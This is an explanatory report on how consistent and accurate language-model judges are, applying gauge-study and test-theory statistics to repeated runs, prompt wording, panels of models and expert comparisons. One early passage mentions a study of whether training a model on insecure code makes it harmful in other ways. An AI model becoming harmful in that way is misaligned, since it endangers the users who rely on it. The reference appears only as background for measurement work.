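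Majority voting helps most on questions the judge already answers fairly consistently. A single verdict matched the judge's own 50-run majority 87% of the time. A majority vote of three runs raised this to about 90%, and a vote of eleven raised it to 95%. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each case only three times, with the same prompt and settings, but used many more cases. Their three models labelled summaries and also compared pairs of chatbot conversations from a benchmark called MT-Bench, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61% of the pairs.

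Schreiber and Goldstein got a very different result with Claude Haiku 4.5. They were studying whether training a model on insecure code makes it harmful in other ways, and used Claude to score the safety of the model's sentences from 0 to 10. When they had Claude score 100 of these sentences three times at temperature zero, the ICC was 0.98.

| Study | Judge | Task | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
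| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | Score good answers, 1–10 | 50 | ICC 0.58 |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | Score good answers, 1–10 | 50 | ICC 0.77 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 | Choose a conversation | 3 | Alpha 0.27 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Choose a conversation | 3 | Alpha 0.51 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen 3 | Choose a conversation | 3 | Alpha 0.56 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 | Label a summary | 3 | Alpha 0.33 |
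| Haldar and Hockenmaier | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Label a summary | 3 | Alpha 0.63 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen 3 | Label a summary | 3 | Alpha 0.79 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Score safety, 0–10 | 3 | ICC 0.98 |

### Why the figures differ so much

The studies in the table differ too much to show that the new model is more reliable than the old ones. Schreiber and Goldstein ran their judge at a temperature of 0, while the ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77 come from runs at a temperature of 1. In a single extra run at 0.3, Claude's scores moved by an average of 0.21 points, so sampling may not explain much of the gap, but nobody in these studies ran Claude at 1.

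The choice of cases probably matters more. Yagubyan picked pairs of good answers, which scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, to make the test hard. Schreiber and Goldstein picked their texts in equal thirds from the low, middle and high scores. Similar cases lower the ICC even if the measurement error stays the same, as with Accumold's parts from a single mould cavity.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Repeated scores in Yagubyan's data had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, or a variance of 0.36. If the answers had been spread evenly from 1 to 10, their variance would have been 8.25 and the ICC would have been 8.25 ÷ (8.25 + 0.36) = 0.96, nearly the figure for Claude. This assumes that the judges would score mediocre answers as consistently as excellent ones, which may be optimistic because scores near the top of the scale have little room to move.

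The ICC can also be high even when scores for a few cases change a lot. Claude gave 94 of the 100 texts the same score in all three runs, and the average standard deviation per text was 0.09 points. The other six texts account for all of this variation, so their standard deviations must have averaged about 1.5 points.

Comparisons within one study are safer. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that repeatability depended on both the model and the task. The three models ranked in the same order on both tasks in the table, and every model was more repeatable at labelling summaries than at choosing between conversations. But the ranking changed when the models scored summaries from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. All three were unreliable on fluency, and Llama, the worst on both other tasks, was the least unreliable.

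In Yagubyan's data, both judges had flip rates under 5% on knowledge questions and higher rates on coding, writing and reasoning. On the two ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27%. With so few questions, that difference is weak evidence about ethics in general.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

A judge's choice between two answers can depend on their order, which has nothing to do with their quality. Yagubyan shuffled the order between runs, so the flip rates combine the effect of order with ordinary run-to-run variation. This matters most at temperature zero, where the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini still contradicted itself on seven questions and split evenly on one of them. Yagubyan suggests batching and rounding as the cause, but the shuffling could also explain the even split, because a perfectly repeatable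 judge that always chose the first answer would split evenly too.

The study's direct evidence of a preference for the first answer is that GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had itself written every answer A, which weakens this evidence because the judge may have favoured the style rather than the position, as Yagubyan acknowledges. A tester can separate the two by running each pair equally often in both orders. The judge has a preference worth reporting only if its verdict follows the answer rather than the position.

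The effect of wording is harder to test because two prompts rarely mean exactly the same thing. Yagubyan gave both judges a second set of instructions for ten of the questions and ran each version 20 times. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons (25%). But the second version also told the judge to work step by step, which arguably makes it a different procedure. And if a judge is nearly evenly split on a question, its majority verdict can change between two sets of 20 runs even if the wording stays the same. Wording alone therefore probably changes the majority verdict in fewer than 25% of comparisons.

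Schreiber and Goldstein cite work from 2024 in which trivial changes to a prompt's layout moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That maximum comes from older models, which were answering test questions rather than giving marks, but it is a good reason for testers to vary the layout too.

The range of the marking scale can also affect a model's scores. Li and colleagues, whose study of six models and twelve graduate students was described earlier, also had each model score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They converted the scores to a common scale and calculated the ICC across the three versions. The ICC would be 1 if the scale made no difference and the judges were perfectly repeatable.

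The ICC averaged 0.95 across the six models for judging whether a text was toxic, 0.96 for moral choices, and only 0.74 for open-ended answers from MT-Bench. The models also differed more on that last task, with ICCs from 0.48 for Mistral, a small model, to 0.87 for Llama. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement between scales is ordinary variation that would have appeared on one scale too. To isolate the effect of the scale, a tester would have to repeat the runs on each scale and compare the variation within each scale with the variation between scales.

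### Replacing the model

A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still disagree with another judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ICC of 0.98, but its scores differed from GPT-4.1-mini's by an average of 2.27 points out of 10 on the same 100 texts, and the alpha between the two models was 0.63. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of the texts a score of exactly 0 or 10, while Claude did so for 39%. In gauge-study terms, Claude had excellent repeatability, but reproducibility across the two models was poor.

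Running each model many times doesn't remove the disagreement between models. After 50 runs each, Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions (kappa = 0.51).

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares the variation between repeated runs of one judge with the variation between different judges. The benchmark, from Germany's federal printing company, helps public offices choose a language model and uses GPT-4o Mini to score the candidates' outputs. The researchers ran this judge ten times on 200 outputs per task, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, and the scores still had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three judges from different companies, the standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.22.

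The differences between judges are thus two to four times as large as the differences between runs, or roughly 5 to 17 times as large in terms of variance. They also follow a pattern. When the judges scored whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score to 90% of the samples. It required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 accepted a reasonable inference. Both readings of "faithful" are defensible, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about the definition.

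Boustanifar and Mansouri did the largest comparison. They gave seven models, each from a different company, the answers that large American companies gave to analysts' questions on 1,946 conference calls. Each model scored every text on thirteen measures, such as sentiment, uncertainty and integrity, using the same prompts at temperature zero. This amounts to a gauge study in which the texts are the parts and the models are the operators.

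On average, only 34% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the texts. Another 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher or lower than others. The remaining 32% came from models reacting differently to particular texts and from any run-to-run variation, which can't be separated because each model scored each text only once. An ICC of 0.34 for a single model corresponds to a gauge ratio of 81%.

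The table shows how much this depended on the measure. The last two columns give the reliability of the average of all seven models, first for ranking the texts (consistency) and then for the scores themselves (absolute agreement).

| Measure | Variance from the texts | Ranking, mean of seven | Scores, mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Integrity | 13% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
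| Share of specific words | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all thirteen | 34% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Averaging seven models' judgments gives a good ranking on most measures, but often not a dependable score, so it would be better suited to choosing a prize winner than to deciding who meets a pass mark.

The models did worst on the measure with the clearest definition. They had to count specific details, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the total number of words. The median count of details ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models also miscounted the words, with totals ranging from a tenth of the true figure to more than double it. Ordinary software would have counted them correctly every time. When the researchers used the correct word counts, the average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.23 to 0.47. A more detailed marking scheme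 can reduce definitional uncertainty, but it helps only if the judge can carry out the instructions.

In other cases, the models interpreted the same passage differently. Best Buy's managers talked about import tariffs on a November 2024 call. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk because of the tariffs. Alibaba's model, Qwen, also mentioned the tariffs but gave the call 0.00.

Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant link between the models' disagreement about a call and five signs of disagreement among analysts and investors, including analysts' forecasts and trading volume. If the models disagreed mostly because the texts were ambiguous, analysts and investors should also have disagreed more after the calls that divided the models. The result doesn't prove that the texts were clear, but it doesn't support the idea that the models' disagreement reflected real ambiguity.

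Newer models agreed more with each other when the researchers gave 250 of the calls to the September 2026 successors of the OpenAI and Google models. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers answered, and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific words. These are rank correlations, so the scores themselves may still differ more than the figures suggest.

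### Testing a judge that makes real decisions

None of these repeated-run studies had a model triage patients, screen job applicants, answer a court's question or mark an exam. *MÖVE* comes closest to official use because it uses German administrative texts, but its judge model scores other models, not citizens' claims. A hospital or exam board therefore needs to run the model repeatedly on its own cases, and these studies are most useful as a guide to designing those runs.

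The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose a judge reverses its usual verdict on a case in 10% of runs. Three runs of that case will all agree 73% of the time, and ten runs 35%. A few runs on each of many cases can estimate how often a judge's verdicts conflict overall, but finding the particular cases on which it is unstable takes many runs of each. A tester can save money by running every case a few times, then doing more runs of the cases that are near a decision limit or showed any disagreement.

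Suppose a model marks exam essays out of 10, the pass mark is 6, and its marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of 0.60, as in Yagubyan's scores. If its average mark for an essay is 6.2, a single run will fail the essay about 37% of the time. Averaging nine runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.20 and the chance of failing to 16%. But if the school switches to a model that marks half a point lower, the nine-run average will fail the same essay about 93% of the time, and averaging more runs will increase that chance.

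An exam board should therefore include a second model in the test, even if it plans to use only one. It should also include borderline cases and spread the runs over quiet and busy hours.

After the test, the board needs a way to detect unannounced updates. It could keep a fixed set of essays and have the judge mark them every week. With 100 essays and a standard deviation of 0.60 per mark, the average has a standard deviation of 0.06, so a shift of 0.3 marks would be easy to detect. The board should also compare the marks essay by essay, since an update could raise the marks for long essays and lower them for short ones without changing the average.

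## Does the gauge model fit language-model judgments?

An exam board can apply the gauge model to essay marks, treating language models as the operators, and statistical software will return variance components whether or not the gauge model's assumptions hold. Most of these assumptions hold only partly for language-model judges, and the assumption that operators make mistakes independently fails worst.

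### A stable value to measure

In the gauge model, a part's value is the average reading it would get from all possible operators. A weld's length doesn't depend on who measures it, so that average is the length, apart from any bias. An essay's text is just as stable, but its quality depends on a marking scheme and on someone's reading of it, so the average is the average opinion of whichever judges the tester has in mind.

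That average can be stable even when individual opinions aren't. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used 50 chatbot responses about state institutions, and nine people had judged which country each response favoured. Agreement between individuals was low (alpha = 0.38), but the ICC of their average was 0.85. So the assumption holds if the tester names the group of judges whose average counts as the value. A different group may give the essay a different value, whereas a weld has the same length whoever measures it.

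### Independent repeats

The gauge model assumes that the error in one repeat is unrelated to the error in the next. New sessions at a temperature above zero come close to meeting this assumption, as long as they really are new. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent each case to each judge three times through an online gateway. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because the gateway had stored the first answers and was returning copies, so the run-to-run variance came out as zero. Anand noticed because the copies had the same response identifier. Testers should log these identifiers and check the software whenever a standard deviation is exactly zero.

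Even genuine repeats can't reveal a mistake that comes from something the tester kept fixed, such as the wording of the prompt.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how misleading the resulting statistics can be. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The 0.522 therefore reflects the answers and the checklists rather than Claude's reliability. To learn about the judge, a tester has to vary the judge or the prompt, or compare the verdicts with the correct ones.

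### Operators from a population

AIAG's formulas assume a random sample of operators, but people testing language models typically pick three or four well-known models and write a few prompts.

Messing solves this by treating prompts as a sample from all reasonable wordings, but judge models and temperatures as fixed choices. The tester can then predict how much an untested wording would change the results, but can only report how the chosen models differ. The sample of wordings may be too narrow, because a language model wrote the prompts as paraphrases of one instruction, and they probably resemble each other more than prompts by different teachers would. Messing therefore treats the estimated effect of wording as a lower limit.

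The choice of models can change the result a lot. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of a model already on the panel. Anand estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 MT-Bench questions would take 25 judges of this mixed kind, but only five if all were like the six current models on the panel. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete without a list of the judges used.

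A vendor may also choose the prompts and models that give the result it wants. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best gained an average of 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over five wordings and three judges cut the gain by 46%. A certifier could prevent most of this by choosing the prompts and models itself.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

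When all the judges make the same mistake, it can look like part of an essay's quality, just as glare from a shared lamp can look like part of a weld's length. Language models are prone to shared mistakes because they learn from overlapping text and their developers train them in similar ways. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that a panel of models can agree for the same wrong reason.

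A simple formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth, where *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Researchers have applied the gauge model to three panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) study the problem in general, while *SynthAVE* (2026) is about labelling products in online shops.

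| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

As a panel grows, its effective number of independent judges approaches 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.36, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.8 independent ones. In the panel of nine, all the judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

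Choosing judges from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate them.

Ba and colleagues adapt the gauge model to look for verdicts that a panel probably got wrong. They convert each judge's probability *p* to log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and split the result into effects of the case, the judge and deliberate changes such as swapping the order of two answers. They then predict each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts. A case gets a high risk score if the panel is nearly evenly split, if judges depart from the predictions, or if the changes affect the verdict.

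In a test of this method with 17 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, the majority verdict was wrong on 34% of all pairs, but on only 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. An exam board could use such scores to decide which essays to send to a human examiner. But the method can't reliably find a mistake that every judge makes under every wording, because it has no correct answers to compare with.

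### Equal error along the scale

The gauge model has a single error variance for all cases. Messing had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses to hazardous requests were safe. The leftover variance ranged from 0.001 for requests for specialised advice to 0.033 for requests about sex crimes, so an average of the two would not be accurate for either category.

The repair is to estimate the error separately for each kind of case and each part of the scale. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for reliability at a particular level of quality:

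reliability = 1 − 1 ÷ (information × variance of true quality)

For a checklist of yes-or-no points, the information is the sum of p(1 − p) over the points, where *p* is the probability of a yes. Suppose a checklist has 20 points and essay quality has a variance of 1 in log-odds. For an average essay with a 50% chance of earning each point, the information is 20 × 0.25 = 5 and the reliability is 0.80. For a strong essay with a 90% chance, the information is 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 and the reliability is 0.44. A school could use this checklist to decide who passes, but the checklist would be much less dependable for awarding a prize.

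### Continuous, unbounded scores

A weld reading can take almost any value, but an essay marked out of 6 can't score above 6, and a verdict has only two possible values. If a judge gives nearly every good essay a 6, its marks for those essays will vary little, and it will look repeatable at the top of the scale merely because it can't give a higher mark.

For verdicts, the variance also depends on the pass rate, which is why kappa fell when the factory made better welds. Log-odds remove the limits at 0% and 100%, but they give much more weight than probabilities do to differences near the ends of the scale. An increase from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log-odds, while an increase from 94% to 99% is 1.84.

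### Where the error comes from in a safety test

Messing crossed the 141 responses with five wordings of the judging prompt, three temperatures and three judge models, and ran each combination eight times. The 50,760 verdicts cost about $12.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 44% |
| Repeated runs and anything unexplained | 28% |
| Real differences between responses | 18% |
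| Wording of the prompt | under 5% |
| Temperature | under 5% |

If real differences between responses account for 18% of the variance, the gauge ratio is about 91%. That is a very poor result, partly because 94% of the verdicts were "safe", which left little room for the responses to differ. The judges agreed on most responses, and much of the variance comes from a few borderline ones.

One of the judges was a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which might have caused the disagreement. Messing therefore repeated the analysis with three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The share due to judges disagreeing about particular responses rose to 61%, so weak judges don't seem to explain the disagreement.

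The variance components also show how to estimate the overall safety rate more precisely. Doubling the number of responses would reduce the estimate's variance by 39%, while relying on one judge would increase it by 106%. Five more runs of each combination would reduce the variance by less than 0.1%. Compared with a single judge and prompt, three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimated rate) but require nine times as many judgments. The full design requires 120 times as many and reduces the standard error by only another 3%.

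These shares depend on the scale. When Messing analysed the same verdicts in log-odds, the largest share rose from 44% to 87%. The sources ranked in the same order, so the advice to add judges still holds, but neither percentage would apply to a test in which half the responses were unsafe.

### Why more data can make an interval worse

People who report a confidence interval for an AI test usually calculate the standard deviation of the scores and divide it by the square root of the number of cases. This leaves out the error from using only one prompt and one judge, which stays the same however many cases they add.

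Suppose essay marks have a standard deviation of 1, and the choice of prompt and judge shifts the average mark by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Essays | Standard error reported | True standard error | How often a "95%" interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 15% |

The estimate improves with more essays, but the interval shrinks much faster than the error. With 10,000 essays, the board's interval would be very narrow and would usually miss the true average.

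Ordinary 95% intervals are least reliable for judgments that have no answer key. In Messing's safety test, they contained the right value 80% of the time, while intervals that included the other sources of error contained it 93% of the time. When models rated political ideology on a five-point scale, the figures were 49% and 93%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers, the ordinary intervals contained the right value 93% of the time because the wording had little effect.

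Messing recommends estimating the components before the main test with a pilot of at least 30 cases, each run five times in each of three wordings, or about 450 calls. A pilot with a single judge can't measure disagreement between judges, so at least some of the cases need a second judge.

### What more test questions can't fix

Suppose an exam board uses one language-model judge to compare two schools. If the judge gives higher marks to the style that one school teaches, that school will have an advantage on every question, and adding questions won't remove it.

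Anand measured this effect with AI systems in place of schools. Forty-two systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) answered questions from MT-Bench and other benchmarks, and the nine judges scored the answers from 0 to 5. When each judge scores each answer once, Anand's formula for the smallest difference that a test can detect between two systems is:

error variance = SI ÷ questions + SJ ÷ judges + R ÷ (questions × judges)

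smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

SI is the variance from systems doing unusually well or badly on particular questions, SJ is the variance from judges favouring particular systems, and R is the remaining variance, including run-to-run variation. The factor of 2 appears because both systems' averages contain error. A judge's general strictness doesn't appear because it affects both systems equally.

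Anand's results for MT-Bench imply values of about 0.286 for SI, 0.029 for SJ and 0.385 for R. With one judge and 30 questions, the error variance is 0.286 ÷ 30 + 0.029 + 0.385 ÷ 30 = 0.051, and the smallest detectable difference is 0.63 points.

| Judges | Questions | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.54 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.47 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.48 |

Adding a second judge helps almost as much as adding unlimited questions, because the number of questions doesn't affect the SJ term. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and Anand found 17 published score improvements on it, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale. All 17 were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference that one judge can detect.

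Reliability has a ceiling for the same reason. With one judge and unlimited questions, the ceiling is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and SJ. For MT-Bench this is 0.044 ÷ (0.044 + 0.029) = 0.60. With only the six current models as judges, the ceiling rises to 0.80.

Better instructions also help. Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers for some subjects. On matched questions and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling reached 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Running each comparison in both orders balances out this advantage.

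The ceiling also applies to human raters. In a set of human ratings of summaries, Anand found that the variance from experts' favouritism towards particular systems was about a third of the variance from real differences between systems. For language models, the figure was 7% to 13%.

Messing's advice to add more cases seems to contradict this because Messing's formula treats a judge's disagreements about different responses as unrelated, so they average out. Favouritism towards a system doesn't average out, because it is the same on every response from that system. Messing's responses came from four systems, so any favouritism would be part of the 44%, and adding responses would help less than the formula predicts.

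### Strict judges and zero estimates

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions ten times each and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the variance components for answers from three of the models.

| Source | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.53 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Repeated answers | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
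| Judges' strictness | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Everything else | 1.49 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Averaging over 80 questions reduces Claude's question variance from 0.39 to 0.005. But if one judge scores everything, its strictness affects every score equally, so the variance from strictness stays at 0.43. With one judge and one answer per question, strictness caused more than 94% of the variance in the average score for all five models.

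The zero means that any differences in quality among Claude's answers were too small to detect in this study, and a zero in a certificate should be read the same way. The formula subtracts the mean square for everything else from the mean square for repeated answers, then divides by the number of judges. Suppose the true component is 0.01, the mean square for everything else is 0.83, and there are five judges. The mean square for repeated answers should then be about 0.83 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.88, but by chance it might be 0.80, which would give an estimate of (0.80 − 0.83) ÷ 5 = −0.006. A variance can't be negative, so Zhu and colleagues report zero, as AIAG does for an interaction.

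CyclicJudge rotates the judges to cancel differences in their strictness, giving the first answer to one judge, the next to another and so on. In simulated tests where both methods used five scores per question, a single judge picked a different winner than the full panel did 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotation. Giving the single judge more answers to score didn't help.

An exam board could use rotation to compare schools, but not to mark pupils. The school averages would be fair, but a pupil could still fail because their essay went to the strictest judge. Rotation also doesn't remove a bias that all five judges share.

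### Models for grades and verdicts

Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exam questions, avoids treating grades as points on a ruler. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version for ordered grades called the graded response model:

probability of a mark of at least k = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (q − b)))

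Here *q* is the quality of the essay, *b* is the threshold for mark *k*, and *a* is how sharply the judge separates good essays from bad ones. Suppose *a* is 2, *q* is 1, and the thresholds for a 4 and a 5 are 0.5 and 1.5. The essay has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4 and a 27% chance of getting at least a 5, so it has a 46% chance of getting exactly a 4. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, and no mark can fall outside the scale.

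Choi and colleagues fitted this model to seven judges, using four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They required the results to vary by no more than 10% between versions, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to come from the cases. No judge met both requirements on every task. When judges scored images, 80% to 96% of the variance came from the cases, but the results varied by 16% to 132% between versions.

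If a judge never gives a 1 or a 2, the data contain no information about the thresholds for those scores. Choi and colleagues therefore compare judges by their estimates of quality rather than by their thresholds.

They also interpret a figure below 70% as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that the figure, like the ICC, depends on how much the cases differ. In Zhu's simulation, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied, although the judge's error rate stayed at 4.7%. The objection seems right. All seven of Choi and colleagues' judges scored between 34% and 53% on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, most likely because nearly all the replies were understandable.

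*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian regression that estimates the effect of each influence on a score. One coefficient might be the effect of using a language model instead of a human grader, and another the effect of the answer's length. The UK AI Security Institute's short guide to the method, *LLM judges on trial*, explains that the analyst picks a version suited to the type of data, such as verdicts, ordered grades or counts of mistakes.

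Suppose the coefficient for a language-model grader is 0.4 in log-odds. The grader would then pass an essay 60% of the time if a human would pass it 50% of the time, and 96% of the time if a human would pass it 94% of the time. The leniency matters most for borderline essays, and a single average difference would hide this.

The Bayesian method returns a range of plausible values with a probability for each, so the results of a study with only three judges will show how uncertain its estimates are for judges in general. The method also avoids estimates of exactly zero. But with so few judges, the results can depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions, and the method can't detect an error that all the judges share.

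### What carries over from perception

A tester can reuse the weld study's design almost unchanged. Every judge should mark every essay several times, in random order and in new sessions. The variance components still sum to the total variance, and the tester can use them to decide whether to add runs, prompts or judges.

The calculations for marks and verdicts need correcting. A tester should use a model for grades or log-odds when many results are near the end of the scale, estimate the error separately for borderline cases, and name the judges and prompts. These corrections would also improve many vision studies, because a camera that passes or fails welds also has to deal with rare failures and error that varies from case to case.

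Two conclusions that are reasonable for weld cameras don't hold for language models. If three camera stations of the same design perform alike, a fourth probably will too, but three language models are poor evidence about a fourth from another company or about next year's version. Agreement between separate instruments on the length of a weld is also some evidence that the length is right, whereas ten language models that agree on a mark may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent judges.

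## Can a system be consistent and still wrong?

It can, and a gauge study won't reveal the error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained why with a short equation in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise is the variability of the errors, and bias is their average. A gauge study estimates only the noise, so a system with an excellent gauge ratio can have a bias of any size.

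Suppose a panel of examiners has marked four essays, and two AI judges then mark each essay twice. One judge bases its marks only on word count, and the other gives every essay a 4.

| Essay | Words | Panel's mark | Word-counting judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 5 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| B | 450 | 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| C | 600 | 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| D | 750 | 2 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

A gauge study would use only the judges' marks. The word-counting judge has no repeat error, and its marks differ a lot between essays, so its gauge ratio is 0% and its ICC is 1, the best possible values. But its marks have a correlation of −0.8 with the panel's, because the longer essays here are mostly the worse ones. This would not show up in the study, because an essay's length is as stable as its quality, and the analysis counts any stable difference between essays as a real one.

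The constant judge has no repeat error either, but its marks don't vary between essays. Its gauge ratio and ICC are both 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and this should alert the tester.

A simple agreement rate would not expose an inspection station that passes every weld, good or bad. Such a station would easily meet a requirement to give the same verdict twice on 98 of 100 welds. The tester therefore also needs to check that the verdicts differ between parts. The sample must include bad welds, because a good inspection system would also pass all 100 welds if they were all sound.

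### How reliability limits accuracy

Classical test theory, the standard model of test scores in psychology, treats a score as a stable part plus random error. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variance, which for repeated runs is the ICC. Random error widens the spread of the scores but has no connection with the truth, so it weakens the correlation between them:

correlation of score with truth = correlation of stable part with truth × √reliability

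A score's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the reliability is 0.81, the limit is 0.90. When GPT-4o-mini scored good answers, its reliability (ICC) was 0.58, so the correlation between a single score and an answer's true quality could be at most 0.76.

Reliability limits how accurate a judge can be, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches that limit. The word-counting judge's reliability allows a correlation as high as 1, but its actual correlation is −0.8. Correlation, like the consistency ICC, also ignores the overall level of the scores.

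Testers usually compare a judge with a panel whose average also contains random error. If the two sets of errors are independent, the highest correlation testers can expect between the judge and the panel average is the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

### Four models and fifteen counsellors

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, measured consistency and accuracy on the same cases. The cases were 18 counselling sessions in Japanese about problems at work, with language models from 2024 playing both counsellor and client. Fifteen counselling experts, most with at least ten years' experience, rated the sessions from 1 to 5, with eight to ten ratings per session. Four newer models then scored every session three times.

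The raters judged five qualities, four of them from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons to change. "Change talk" is what a client says in favour of changing, and "sustain talk" is what they say against it. For each model, the table gives the ICC between single runs, then the average difference from the experts in points.

| Quality | One expert (ICC) | Average of 15 experts (ICC) | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
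|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.85, +0.73 | 0.94, +0.83 | 0.86, −0.08 | 0.96, +0.12 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.66, +1.18 | 0.38, +1.50 | 0.33, +0.93 | 0.46, +0.99 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.92, +0.76 | 0.95, +0.46 | 0.90, −0.02 | 0.93, +0.37 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.92, +0.99 | 0.84, +0.69 | 0.85, +0.42 | 0.93, +0.62 |
| Overall | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.72, +1.53 | 0.51, +1.93 | 0.82, +1.17 | 0.81, +1.37 |

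In the first row, the 0.94 compares Gemini with itself, which a gauge study would call repeatability, while the 0.20 compares different human experts, which it would call reproducibility. Someone selling an AI evaluator could misleadingly quote these figures as a comparison between Gemini and a human expert. The experts rated each session only once, so their repeatability is unknown.

Gemini was more repeatable than Claude on change talk, but its scores were 0.83 points too high on average, while Claude's were almost level with the experts'. The spread of Gemini's scores implies a run-to-run variance of about 0.07, and the square of its bias is 0.69. Averaging a thousand runs would remove nearly all of the variance but would not reduce the bias.

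More computation didn't help either. When Kiuchi and colleagues raised three of the models from low or default reasoning effort to the maximum, each model's average distance from the experts grew slightly.

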